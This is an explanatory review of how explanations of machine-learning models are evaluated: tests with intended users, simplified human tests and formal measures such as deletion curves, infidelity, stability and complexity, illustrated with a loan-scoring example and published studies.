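# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: tests without people, tests with people, and measures fitted to different stakeholders

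## The three levels at which explanations are evaluated

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a loan application into a credit score or a chest scan into a diagnosis. Many accurate models contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the model produced a particular output. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain these outputs.

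An explanation of an AI system can be false, or true but useless to the person who receives it, so researchers need ways to test explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced a widely used scheme that sorts these tests into three levels: experiments with the intended users doing real work, experiments with people doing a simplified task, and formal measures that involve no people.

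### What an explanation looks like

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula 50 + 0.5 × income − 5 × missed payments, with income in thousands, and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. The average applicant earns 40, has missed one payment and scores 65. One applicant earns 30 and has missed four payments. She scores 45, so the bank refuses her.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its influence on the prediction. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) describes the natural choice for a linear formula like the bank's, which is to multiply each input's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Her income contributes 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5 and her missed payments contribute −5 × (4 − 1) = −15. Together they add up to −20, the full difference between her score and the average score. SHAP,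 a popular attribution method based on game theory, gives the same answer for a linear model with independent inputs. But real inputs often move together, and complex models combine them in ways that a simple sum can't capture. Hancox-Li and Kumar warn that a reader who then takes each number as the separate effect of one input will be mistaken.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would change the prediction. If the applicant had missed one payment instead of four, she would have scored 60 and received the loan. If only her income had been different, she would have had to earn twice as much to receive it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, single out counterfactuals as a type of explanation with a precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. They add that a counterfactual can match the model perfectly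 and still be useless to the applicant, for instance if it requires her to be younger.

If the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network, it can explain the network's decisions with a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates the opaque one, either everywhere or near a single case. The best-known method, LIME, generates many altered versions of an application, records the network's score for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model serve as a feature attribution, so the two types of explanation overlap. A short decision tree could also serve as the surrogate, with a rule such as "refuse if more than two payments were missed". Sokol and Vogt (2024) point out in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that LIME has three separable parts, each with its own settings, which represent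 the inputs, sample the variants and generate the explanation.

Those settings matter because a surrogate can be a bad copy. *Fidelity*, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, while *plausibility* is how well the explanation fits what people expect. Suppose the surrogate puts most of the weight on the applicant's postcode. The network may really rely on postcodes, or LIME may have fitted its small model badly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) stress in *Unifying VXAI* that a person who looks at a surprising explanation cannot confidently tell a flawed model from a flawed explanation method.

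### Why anyone needs an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as a system's ability to give a person an explanation, or to present itself "in understandable terms". They concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, and much of their argument concerns when people need explanations at all. Machines that sort mail by postal code and systems that keep aircraft from colliding do without them, either because errors do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem so thoroughly in real use that people trust the system despite its imperfections.

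In their view, explanations are needed when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that something important is missing from the objective, the data or the tests. They distinguish this from uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and reason with. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody has quantified. For example, a scientist who wants knowledge cannot specify "knowledge" as a target for optimisation. The designers of a complex system cannot list every scenario in which it might fail, and a lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Even two objectives that can be stated exactly, such as privacy and accuracy, may trade off in ways that nobody fully knows.

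The tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2017) illustrates the distinction with a medical case. Models built in the 1990s to predict deaths from pneumonia included the rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk. Doctors regarded asthmatic patients as high-risk and treated them aggressively, and the recorded outcomes reflected that treatment. More records from the same hospitals would have made the estimate more certain but no safer to act on, whereas a doctor who reads the rule can see the problem at once.

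On this account, explanations reveal gaps in the formal statement of the problem. If people turn to explanations because formal objectives leave things out, a formula for scoring explanations may leave things out too. That is a good reason to involve people somewhere in the evaluation.

### Who takes part and what they do

| Level | Who takes part | What happens | Cost | What a good result can show |
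|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, typically domain experts | They do their real task, or a shorter part of it | Highest: experts' time, careful design | The explanation helps these users with this task |
| Human-grounded | People in general, often laypeople | They do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate: a larger and cheaper pool of participants | People can understand or use explanations of this sort |
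| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computer calculates a formal measure | Lowest | The explanation has a certain formal property |

*Application-grounded* evaluation judges an explanation by the outcome of the task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors should use it to diagnose patients, and the researcher should measure whether this leads to more errors caught, new facts found or less discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare this with judging a homework-hint system by whether students do better on a later test. They also ask researchers to use a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help with the same task. An experiment can use a simpler or partial version of the task to save the experts' time and still count as application-grounded, as long as experts take part.

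*Human-grounded* evaluation replaces the real task with a simpler one, so it needs another way to judge explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three. In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong, as when a bank's model refuses a creditworthy applicant. In counterfactual simulation, participants see the input, the output and the explanation and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Using a simpler task costs less and also lets experimenters hold the task's complexity fixed, which is hard to do on a hospital ward. They can then test, for example, which explanations people understand under severe time pressure.

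*Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a formal definition of interpretability as a proxy for the quality that matters. A common proxy is sparsity, the use of few features. These tests require no participants or ethics approval. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that they also avoid small and biased samples but, because they involve no people, cannot show whether the explanation helps anyone.

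Doshi-Velez and Kim write that this level, which relies on formal proxies, is most appropriate once researchers have validated the class of models or the property in question, for example through human-grounded experiments. Showing that a new method yields sparser models than its rivals bears on interpretability only if earlier experiments with people have shown that sparsity is the right goal. They allow exceptions for methods that are still immature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Later work has often dropped the validation condition, and Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers now optimise formal measures without checking whether those measures correlate with usefulness in any application. They propose treating claims such as "sparsity helps" or "stability helps" as hypotheses and testing them for each task, which applies the 2017 condition task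 by task.

A second rule, which applies at all the levels, is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim to help radiologists should run an experiment with radiologists, or at least a human experiment on a closely related task. Formal measures are enough if they claim only to have found a faster way of fitting sparse models.

### The factors and the matrix

Nobody can run an application-grounded study for every pairing of method and task. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore proposed two lists of features that they hypothesized would let results from one task apply to another.

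Four features concern the task:

- **Global or local.** A scientist may want the general patterns in a model, such as what governs the formation of galaxies, while a rejected applicant wants the reasons for one decision.
- **Area and severity of incompleteness.** The gap may lie in the inputs, the costs, the constraints or elsewhere, and it may be small or large. Idle curiosity about how self-driving cars decide differs from a wish to check a fixed list of dangerous scenarios.
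- **Time.** A nurse at the bedside or an operator running a plant must understand an explanation quickly. Someone auditing for discrimination may have hours.
- **User expertise.** Experienced people group details into larger units, and may prefer a bigger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

The paper describes the features of the method in terms of *cognitive chunks*, the basic units of an explanation. A chunk may be a raw measurement, a derived idea such as "neurological disorder", or a typical example. The form and number of chunks both matter, and they interact, since one typical example can carry far more information than one measurement. Chunks may also have a structure, when rules or hierarchies define new units from old ones and so limit how much a reader must hold in mind at once. Another feature is whether the chunks combine in simple ways. For example,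 a model in which more missed payments always lower the score is easier to follow than one in which they sometimes raise it. The last feature is how well people understand any uncertainty shown.

To find out which features matter, they proposed a matrix in which each row is a real task, each column is an explanation method, and each cell records how well people performed that task with that method. One cell might record how well a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia among American patients under 30. A standard technique, matrix factorisation, gives every task *i* a short list of numbers *u* and every method *j* a list *v* of the same length, chosen so that the sum of products *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂ + … comes close to the observed performance. Online shops predict what a customer will like in much the same way. A researcher could use these lists to identify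 promising methods for a new task before running the full set of studies.

The numbers have no labels, so the researcher would have to guess what each one might represent, such as time pressure, and then check the guess with inexpensive human-grounded experiments on simulated tasks. Filling the cells is expensive, because ten tasks and ten methods make a hundred cells, and each one requires a study in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for shared repositories of problems with experts available to judge the methods. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list the design of "gold standard" datasets and benchmarks for explanation among the field's open problems.

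### Two levels or three

Many later authors use two categories. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute a distinction between "human-grounded" and "functionality-grounded" evaluation to Doshi-Velez and Kim, and they place both laypeople and experts in the human-grounded category. Speith and Langer describe similar pairs from other writers, such as "user-based" and "heuristic-based". The spelling "functionality-grounded" does not reliably indicate a two-category scheme, since *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) also uses it but keeps all three levels.

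Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued measures that need no people, sorting those from 362 publications into 41 groups, so the merger does little harm to their work. But it hides important differences from a reader who wants to know whether an explanation works. Students who guess a model's output from a bar chart and oncologists who choose treatments fall into the same category, although they differ in what they know, what they are doing and how serious a mistake would be. Sokol and Vogt note that realistic evaluations with experts can give very different results from simplified ones, but the two-way split has no place to record that difference.

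Speith and Langer propose a classification that cuts across the levels. An explanation method supplies information, the information is supposed to produce understanding, and the understanding is supposed to lead to the outcome people wanted, such as justified trust or better joint performance of human and machine. A test can examine the information, the understanding or the outcome. Fidelity measures and satisfaction questionnaires examine the information. Quizzes about the system examine understanding, as do measures of a model's size, on the assumption that small models are easier to understand. Debugging success and work efficiency are outcomes, and Speith and Langer found no outcome measure that works without people.

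The chain helps most when an experiment fails, or succeeds for the wrong reason. An explanation might raise trust only because a decision looks more justified with some text beside it. A study that measured only trust would count this as a success, but also quizzing the participants could reveal that they had learned nothing. The chain also guards against misuse of the 2017 labels, because recruiting surgeons does not by itself make a study application-grounded. If the surgeons only rate their satisfaction, the study examines the information but does not measure anything about the surgery.

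### Whether the levels ignore the setting

Hancox-Li and Kumar object to the search for common standards. They cite Doshi-Velez and Kim among those who hope for universal benchmarks, and argue that an explanation can be good only for particular people and purposes. One study they cite found that SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data, while another found that SHAP's explanations fit human intuition well. A benchmark based on either result would mislead people who cared about the other. They also criticise experiments in which workers from online platforms judge explanations without knowing what the predictions are for. Sokol and Vogt likewise find that researchers often neglect context when they choose measures, and suspect that this explains many of the field's contradictory results.

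The objection is only partly fair to the 2017 paper. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations in the setting where they will be used. The paper lists time pressure and expertise among the features of a task, and its matrix has a row for every task because a method may do well on one and badly on another. The objection does apply to the middle level, where Doshi-Velez and Kim say that an evaluation should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation, with no specific end-goal in mind.

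Despite their own complaint, Sokol and Vogt give the best defence of testing some things out of context. They compare an explanation system to software, which engineers test part by part before they test the whole. The match between LIME's small model and the network near a given application can be measured mathematically, and the result is the same for a loan officer and a regulator. But how the explanation should be displayed, and whether it helps, depends on who is looking. A good evaluation plan therefore identifies in advance which findings will carry over between settings. Sokol and Vogt also argue that a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation, such as counterfactuals, needs only algorithmic tests, since others have already tested that type on people. This is harder to accept, because an explanation of a well-tested type can still be unhelpful, as when a counterfactual tells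 an applicant that they would have to be younger.

### How often researchers test on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how much of the field's research involves people. With a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable or interpretable AI in the title or abstract. A narrower search for titles or abstracts that suggested human testing left 253. Three people scored each of these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. The remaining 109 contained no human study.

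The 0.7% depends heavily on the narrower search, which required a paper's title or abstract to contain a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list includes neither "study" nor "participants", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 participants" would not match on those words. Nor would one in which twelve radiologists read scans with and without explanations. Authors may also leave the experiment out of the abstract. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) allowed for this by keeping papers that never mentioned a user study but whose results suggested one. Nora Smith, the librarian on Suh's team, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that the difficulty was writing a single search that would catch the right papers without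 too many irrelevant ones.

Other searches found far more papers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) used "user study" as a search term and found over one hundred candidate papers in five years of just nine conferences. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times the number that Suh and colleagues found. The denominator is also broad, because it includes any paper with "XAI" in its abstract. Some of these papers use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that broad tests of human understanding are probably unnecessary. They think such cases are few and point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

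Counts over narrower sets of papers are higher still. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to analyze 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 11% claimed a user study while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) put the share with a user study at around 20%, roughly constant from 2014 to 2020. The 0.7% is best read as a lower bound. For papers at the main conferences, 10% to 20% is more believable, which is still a small minority in a field whose stated purpose is to make models understandable to people.

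None of these counts separates laypeople from intended users. Suh and colleagues scored all human experiments the same, and report that many of the 128 papers used college students, some relied on two or three experts, and 13 did not state the number of participants. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of their 607 papers did little to reflect real users and working conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes application-grounded evaluations of feature attributions as rare but often the most relevant to decisions.

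## Measuring explanations without people

Functionally grounded evaluation scores an explanation with a formula. Dembinsky and colleagues give the broadest view of these scores, covering 41 groups of measures that each assess at least one of seven properties. Fidelity is the most common property, with 18 groups measuring it directly and three more in part. Twelve groups measure plausibility. The rest measure whether an explanation is short (parsimony), whether similar inputs get similar explanations (continuity), whether repeated runs on one input agree (consistency), whether every input gets an explanation (coverage) and how fast the method runs (efficiency).

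The groups also differ in what an evaluator needs:

| What the evaluator needs | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the explanation and the input | 13 | Counting the features in the explanation |
| The model's outputs or internal activity as well | 13 | Checking how often a surrogate agrees with the model |
| Altered inputs to run through the model | 7 | Deleting the top-ranked features |
| An altered or retrained model | 6 | Randomising a network's weights |
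| A dataset or model with a known right answer | 2 | Comparing a heatmap with the object that decides the label |

Some measures need only the explanation, the model's outputs or altered inputs, so they can test the specific explanation a user will receive. Measures that require retraining a model or building a special dataset test an explanation method in general. Most of the research concerns feature attributions. Researchers have applied only two of the groups of measures to explanations in ordinary language, and explanations of what happens inside language models need separate measures.

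Few of the 41 measures come with a threshold for a good score. An engineer can tell that an explanation scoring 0.6 for fidelity beats one scoring 0.4 on the same model and data, but not whether it is good enough to rely on. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest at least comparing it with a random explanation.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A *deletion curve* tests whether the features at the top of an attribution's ranking really drive the model's output. The evaluator replaces the top-ranked feature with some neutral value, records the output, replaces the next feature as well, and goes on until nothing of the original input is left. If the ranking is right, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An *insertion curve* starts from a fully neutral input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026),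 in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, write the area as an average over the *d* features:

AUC = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d) / d

Here cᵢ is the model's score after *i* steps.

The result depends heavily on the neutral value. Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b and the input has a = 1 and b = 3, so the output is 9. If the neutral value is zero, removing b lowers the output by 6 and removing a lowers it by 3. If the neutral value is instead the average in the training data, and the averages are a = 0 and b = 2.9, removing b lowers the output by only 0.2, while removing a still lowers it by 3.

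| Replacement values | Drop from removing a | Drop from removing b | Deletion area, a first | Deletion area, b first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Averages | 3 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

A smaller area is better, so b should come first if the evaluator uses zeros, and a should come first if the evaluator uses averages. Both orders are correct, because most of this input's output comes from b when it is compared with an input that has no b, but its b is ordinary and its a is unusual when it is compared with a typical input.

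In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that which method scores best for a linear model depends on what replaces a feature's value. With zeros, methods that in effect multiply each weight by the feature's value score best. If the evaluator adds random noise to a feature instead, methods that rank features by their weights alone score best. In the example, multiplying ranks b first (6 against 3), while the weights alone rank a first (3 against 2).

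Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed depending on whether deleted parts of the image were replaced with zeros, average values, noise or shuffled patches, so a researcher could choose the replacement that favours a preferred method. In a smaller comparison by Møller and colleagues, three methods kept the same order on one image classifier under noise, zeros and blurring, although the best method's score fell from 0.47 with zeros to 0.26 with blurring. Picard and colleagues compared many more methods, which gives those with similar scores more chances to change order.

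### Inputs unlike the training data

Insertion gives more stable rankings, but the stability comes from testing the network mostly on images unlike its training data. When Picard and colleagues ran insertion with 11 replacements on 14,000 explanations, the order of the methods stayed fairly stable. Insertion starts from an image that is all replacement and resembles nothing in the training data, and 80% of the area builds up while the image is still very unusual. With deletion, 80% of the area comes from images that still resemble the training data. A method can therefore get a high insertion score by making the image resemble the training data in a few steps, even if it doesn't find the features that mattered in the original photograph.

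Every measure that alters inputs risks creating unrealistic ones. When black squares cover a dog's head and the classifier's confidence falls, the cause may be the missing head or the strange squares. In a bank's data, replacing an applicant's age with the average could create a record of a 40-year-old who has worked for 45 years.

A good replacement should remove information and keep the input realistic. Picard and colleagues found that none of the usual replacements did both, and that the network often detected an object with high confidence in images made entirely of replacement values. They instead generate an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and take the replacement pixels from it. This improved the trade-off between the two goals, but the evaluator needs a new replacement for every model.

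*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness to require that attributions predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of altering the input, and that the model's training has prepared it for inputs altered in that way. A developer can prepare the model, for instance by hiding random parts of the training examples, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't.

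### Using the values as well as the order

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. *Infidelity* also uses the values. The evaluator subtracts a random change I from the input x, uses the attribution φ to predict the resulting drop in output, and compares the prediction with the real drop. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a formula equivalent to this:

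infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The term φ·I multiplies each feature's attribution by the change in that feature and adds up the results. Zero is a perfect score.

For f = 3a + 2b, an attribution of (3, 2), which lists the weights, has an infidelity of zero for any set of changes. An attribution of (3, 6), which multiplies the weights by the input's values, does badly. If b falls by 1, the predicted drop is 6 and the real drop is 2.

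*Faithfulness correlation* reverses the result. The evaluator replaces fixed-size sets of features, adds up the attributions in each set, and calculates the correlation between these sums and the drops in output. Replacing one feature at a time with zero produces drops of 3 and 6. The attribution (3, 6) matches them exactly and gets a correlation of 1, while (3, 2) gets −1, the worst possible score. With only two features, no score between these is possible. The two measures conflict because infidelity treats the 2 as a rate, two units of output per unit of b, whereas the correlation treats it as b's whole contribution.

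A looser check is whether the attributions add up to the difference between this output and the output for a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a separate definition of faithfulness. With zeros as the reference, attributions of 3 and 6 pass because they add up to 9. Attributions of 9 and 0 also pass, even though they give b no influence. Methods designed to guarantee the correct sum always pass.

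Other types of explanation have simpler checks. For a surrogate model, the evaluator counts how often its output agrees with the original model's, across a whole dataset or near one input. Two models can agree on every output and still rely on different features, so some researchers also compare their attributions. For a counterfactual, the basic check is whether the proposed change alters the prediction.

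### Changing the model

Retraining the model is one way to try to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In the best-known version, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), the evaluator removes the top-ranked features from every training example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and compares its accuracy with the original's. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the explanation method finds informative features. Because the new model learned from altered inputs, their unfamiliarity can't explain the fall.

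The drawback of retraining is that the evaluator is then studying a different model. Suppose a bank's records contain both missed payments and a credit rating that reflects them, and the bank's model uses only missed payments. An explanation that names missed payments is correct, but if the evaluator removes them and retrains, the new model will learn to use the rating and lose little accuracy, so the explanation gets a poor score. ROAR measures how much information the chosen features carry on average, and Dembinsky and colleagues note that it doesn't directly assess the explanation of any particular decision.

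*Parameter randomisation* is a more basic test of whether the explanation depends on what the model has learned. The evaluator replaces a network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, generates the explanation again and measures its similarity to the original, which should be low. A heatmap that only traces the outlines of objects may look sensible, but it will look the same for the randomised network. The test can only detect failures, because a method that outputs random numbers would also pass.

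In a related test, the evaluator trains a second model on shuffled labels, so that there is nothing meaningful to learn, and checks that its explanations differ from those of the properly trained model. Another test looks for changes that should not appear. The evaluator shifts all the inputs by a constant and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The model's behaviour stays the same, so any change in the explanation comes from the explanation method.

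### Known answers and plausible answers

The most common approach in the review, used in 119 publications, is to compare explanations with a reference answer. In 50 of these, the researchers used synthetic data for which they knew what determines the label. One dataset contains pictures of flowers with different petals and marks the region that a heatmap should highlight. Other researchers insert a small trigger pattern that changes the model's prediction, then check whether the explanation points to the trigger. The score may be the share of the attribution that falls inside the correct region, or whether the highest attribution value falls there.

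These tests assume that a model that gives the right label uses the intended evidence. It may have used other evidence instead, and some synthetic datasets accidentally make this possible. Testing only on correct and confident predictions reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

A stricter option is to explain a model so simple that anyone can read its workings. Even then, there may be several right answers. For f = 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 3, three explanations are all accurate: (3, 2) gives the effect of a unit change in each input, (3, 6) gives each input's contribution compared with zero, and (3, 0.2) gives each input's contribution compared with the average. An evaluator who takes one of these as the ground truth will mark down a method designed to produce another.

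The remaining 69 publications used references from people, who either marked the evidence they considered relevant or had already drawn boxes around objects for another purpose. Comparing explanations with these references measures plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a trivial explanation, such as always highlighting the centre of the image, can score well, and that an accurate explanation of a model with odd reasoning will score badly.

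In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration treat plausibility and fidelity as separate criteria. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in a known place, to test two methods that draw heatmaps for a lesion-detecting network. They measured plausibility by *intersection over union*, the area shared by the highlighted region and the lesion divided by the total area the two cover. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see what changes, scored clearly higher than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's overall activity.

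However, the lesion's position is a fact about the image, so the score doesn't show whether the detector relied on the lesion. If a detector had learned to react to a mark in the corner, an accurate heatmap would highlight the corner and score close to zero. Similarly, no doctor would find the rule that asthma protects pneumonia patients plausible, but it described the models correctly.

### Stability under small changes

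To measure *sensitivity*, an evaluator makes slightly altered copies of an input, explains each one, and calculates how far each new attribution is from the original input's attribution. Average sensitivity is the mean of these distances, and max-sensitivity is the largest. Lower values are better, and there is no upper limit.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied both metrics to 32 datasets and three types of model, using 20 altered copies of each input. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP that works for any model) and feature ablation, which replaces each feature in turn with its average and records the change in output. They grouped the models by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, and separated the inputs that all three models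 classified correctly from those that all three got wrong.

Stability was a poor guide to fidelity. For models with F1 scores of 90% to 95%, on inputs that every model got right, LIME was more stable than Kernel SHAP, with an average sensitivity of 0.18 against 1.36. But LIME also had lower fidelity, with a mean of 0.13 against 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. An explanation that names the same feature for every input would be perfectly stable, but it would give the user no information about the case at hand.

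The average can also hide rare failures. For feature ablation, in a group of inputs that all the models got wrong, the mean average sensitivity was only 0.27, while the highest max-sensitivity was 72.6. LIME and Kernel SHAP also rely on random samples, so their explanations may differ between two runs on the same input. An evaluator should measure that variation first to avoid attributing all of the differences to the altered copies.

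Lago and colleagues altered images in ways familiar to clinicians, such as lowering the X-ray dose or rotating the image. The detector's accuracy stayed steady, but its heatmaps changed noticeably. They conclude that evaluators should check stability first. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, which is more convincing because the model itself may be unstable. If a tiny change in income switches a model from one rule to another, an accurate explanation has to change too. Some versions of the stability measure partly address this by using only altered inputs that leave the prediction unchanged.

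### Size and entropy

The simplest measure of simplicity is a count. It might be the number of features in an attribution, the depth of a surrogate tree, the number of rules in a list or the number of changes in a counterfactual. Most attribution methods give every feature at least a small value, so a count needs a cut-off. Entropy avoids this. The evaluator divides the size of each attribution by the total to get its share p, and calculates

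complexity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_d ln p_d)

The result ranges from zero, when one feature has the whole share, to ln *d*, when all *d* features have equal shares. With two features, the maximum is 0.69. The attribution (3, 6) has a complexity of 0.64, and (3, 0.2) has a complexity of 0.23. Both explain the same output of the same model, and the second looks much simpler only because it compares the input with the average instead of with zero.

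The maximum complexity score rises with the number of features, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Pereira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between complexity and the number of features in a dataset. A low score also doesn't show that an explanation is good, because an attribution that puts everything on one arbitrary feature scores zero, the best possible score. If a model uses 50 features, a short explanation must leave most of them out. Measuring how much people gain from the shorter version requires experiments with people.

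### Why measures of fidelity disagree

Two common measures for explanations that pick out a set of features also conflict, in a similar way to infidelity and faithfulness correlation. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the model's score after the evaluator deletes the chosen features, and should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop after the evaluator deletes everything else, and should be small.

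A classifier might give a film review a score of 0.9 for being positive. The word "superb" or "wonderful" alone adds 0.6, and both together also add 0.6. The word "touching" adds 0.3. One explanation names "superb" and another names "touching".

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "touching" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

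"Touching" ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting "superb" changes nothing as long as "wonderful" remains, but "superb" ranks higher on sufficiency, because it alone supports more of the score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

One measure of fidelity can also show large differences between explanation methods when another shows almost none. Pereira and colleagues used two such measures. Their "faithfulness estimate" measures how well attributions match the changes in output when the evaluator alters features, and "selectivity" is a deletion test in which lower is better. For models with F1 scores of 70% to 75%, on inputs that every model got right, the faithfulness estimates were 0.20 for LIME, 0.45 for Kernel SHAP and 0.91 for feature ablation. The selectivity scores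 were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more precise measurement would not resolve disagreements between measures of fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. They rewrote eight measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare, the test to apply to each comparison, and the way to combine the results. The measures differ in these parts, so they will disagree even when each is calculated perfectly. For example, an explanation that highlights the word "superb" could mean that the model's score depends on that word or that the word is enough to produce the score. An evaluator has to decide which meaning users will rely on before choosing a measure.

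Their example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The official guidance describes two acceptable ways to find these reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. This is the same choice as between zeros and averages for f = 3a + 2b, and it can change the reasons an applicant receives.

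Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in their scores among groups of related features, and reporting the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation. They find that the legal setting supports some parts of that choice but leaves others unjustified. Identifying the parts that still need defending is more useful than ranking fidelity measures in general.

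### Explanations that optimise the measure

Feature ablation scored 0.91 on the faithfulness estimate, but the two work in nearly the same way, by replacing features and recording the change in output. Pereira and colleagues suspect that this overlap raises the correlation, and they consider selectivity a fairer way to compare feature ablation with the other two methods. Counterfactual methods have a similar problem. Many of them search for small, realistic changes, and their developers then report that the changes are small and realistic. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

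Møller and colleagues trained a second network, Ra-NEM, to produce attributions that optimise the insertion and deletion areas, and tested it on 1,000 images and four image classifiers. Its average score, the insertion area minus the deletion area, was 0.49, compared with 0.42 for RISE, a popular method based on hiding random parts of the image. Ra-NEM had the best score on three of the classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, an older network.

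They argue that if these curves capture what people mean by faithfulness, optimising them directly is more principled than inventing another heuristic. On other measures, Ra-NEM had the lowest average sensitivity of the nine methods, and randomising the classifier's weights changed its attributions almost completely. On ResNet50, blacking out the 17% of the image ranked highest by Ra-NEM was enough on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24% for RISE.

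The results for stability and randomisation are evidence that Ra-NEM did not simply exploit the curves. The blacking-out test is weaker evidence because it again deletes pixels in order of rank, with a replacement that was used in Ra-NEM's training. Møller and colleagues also say that only the order of Ra-NEM's values is meaningful, not their size, so it might do poorly on infidelity, which they did not test. A comparison on data with a known answer would be more informative than another deletion test.

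### Testing the measures

Researchers can test a measure much as psychologists test a questionnaire. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team applied reliability tests from psychometrics to fidelity measures for heatmaps and found that the measures did not all capture the same notion of fidelity. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) draws on the same study to argue that fidelity should not be the only criterion for judging explanations.

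A measure should at least separate real explanations from random ones. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies this check to sets of models that fit the same data about equally well. A fidelity score based on rank correlation averaged between 0.63 and 0.71 on Californian house prices and about 0.3 on wine quality, while random attributions scored about zero on both. The measure passes, but the gap between the datasets is hard to interpret. The wine data have 11 correlated chemical features, so the explanations may be less accurate there, or the test may work less well when the evaluator changes one feature and leaves the features correlated with it unchanged.

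Software makes all these measures easy to run. Quantus, the most comprehensive toolkit, has more than 30, including nine for fidelity by Pereira and colleagues' count. Captum, which they used to generate the explanations, has two. Many measures were first developed for images and are awkward to apply to other data. To use selectivity in Quantus, Pereira and colleagues had to format each table row as an image, with one feature per pixel. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that adapts unit tests from programming to attribution methods, describes infidelity as a measure of faithfulness and max-sensitivity as a measure of robustness.

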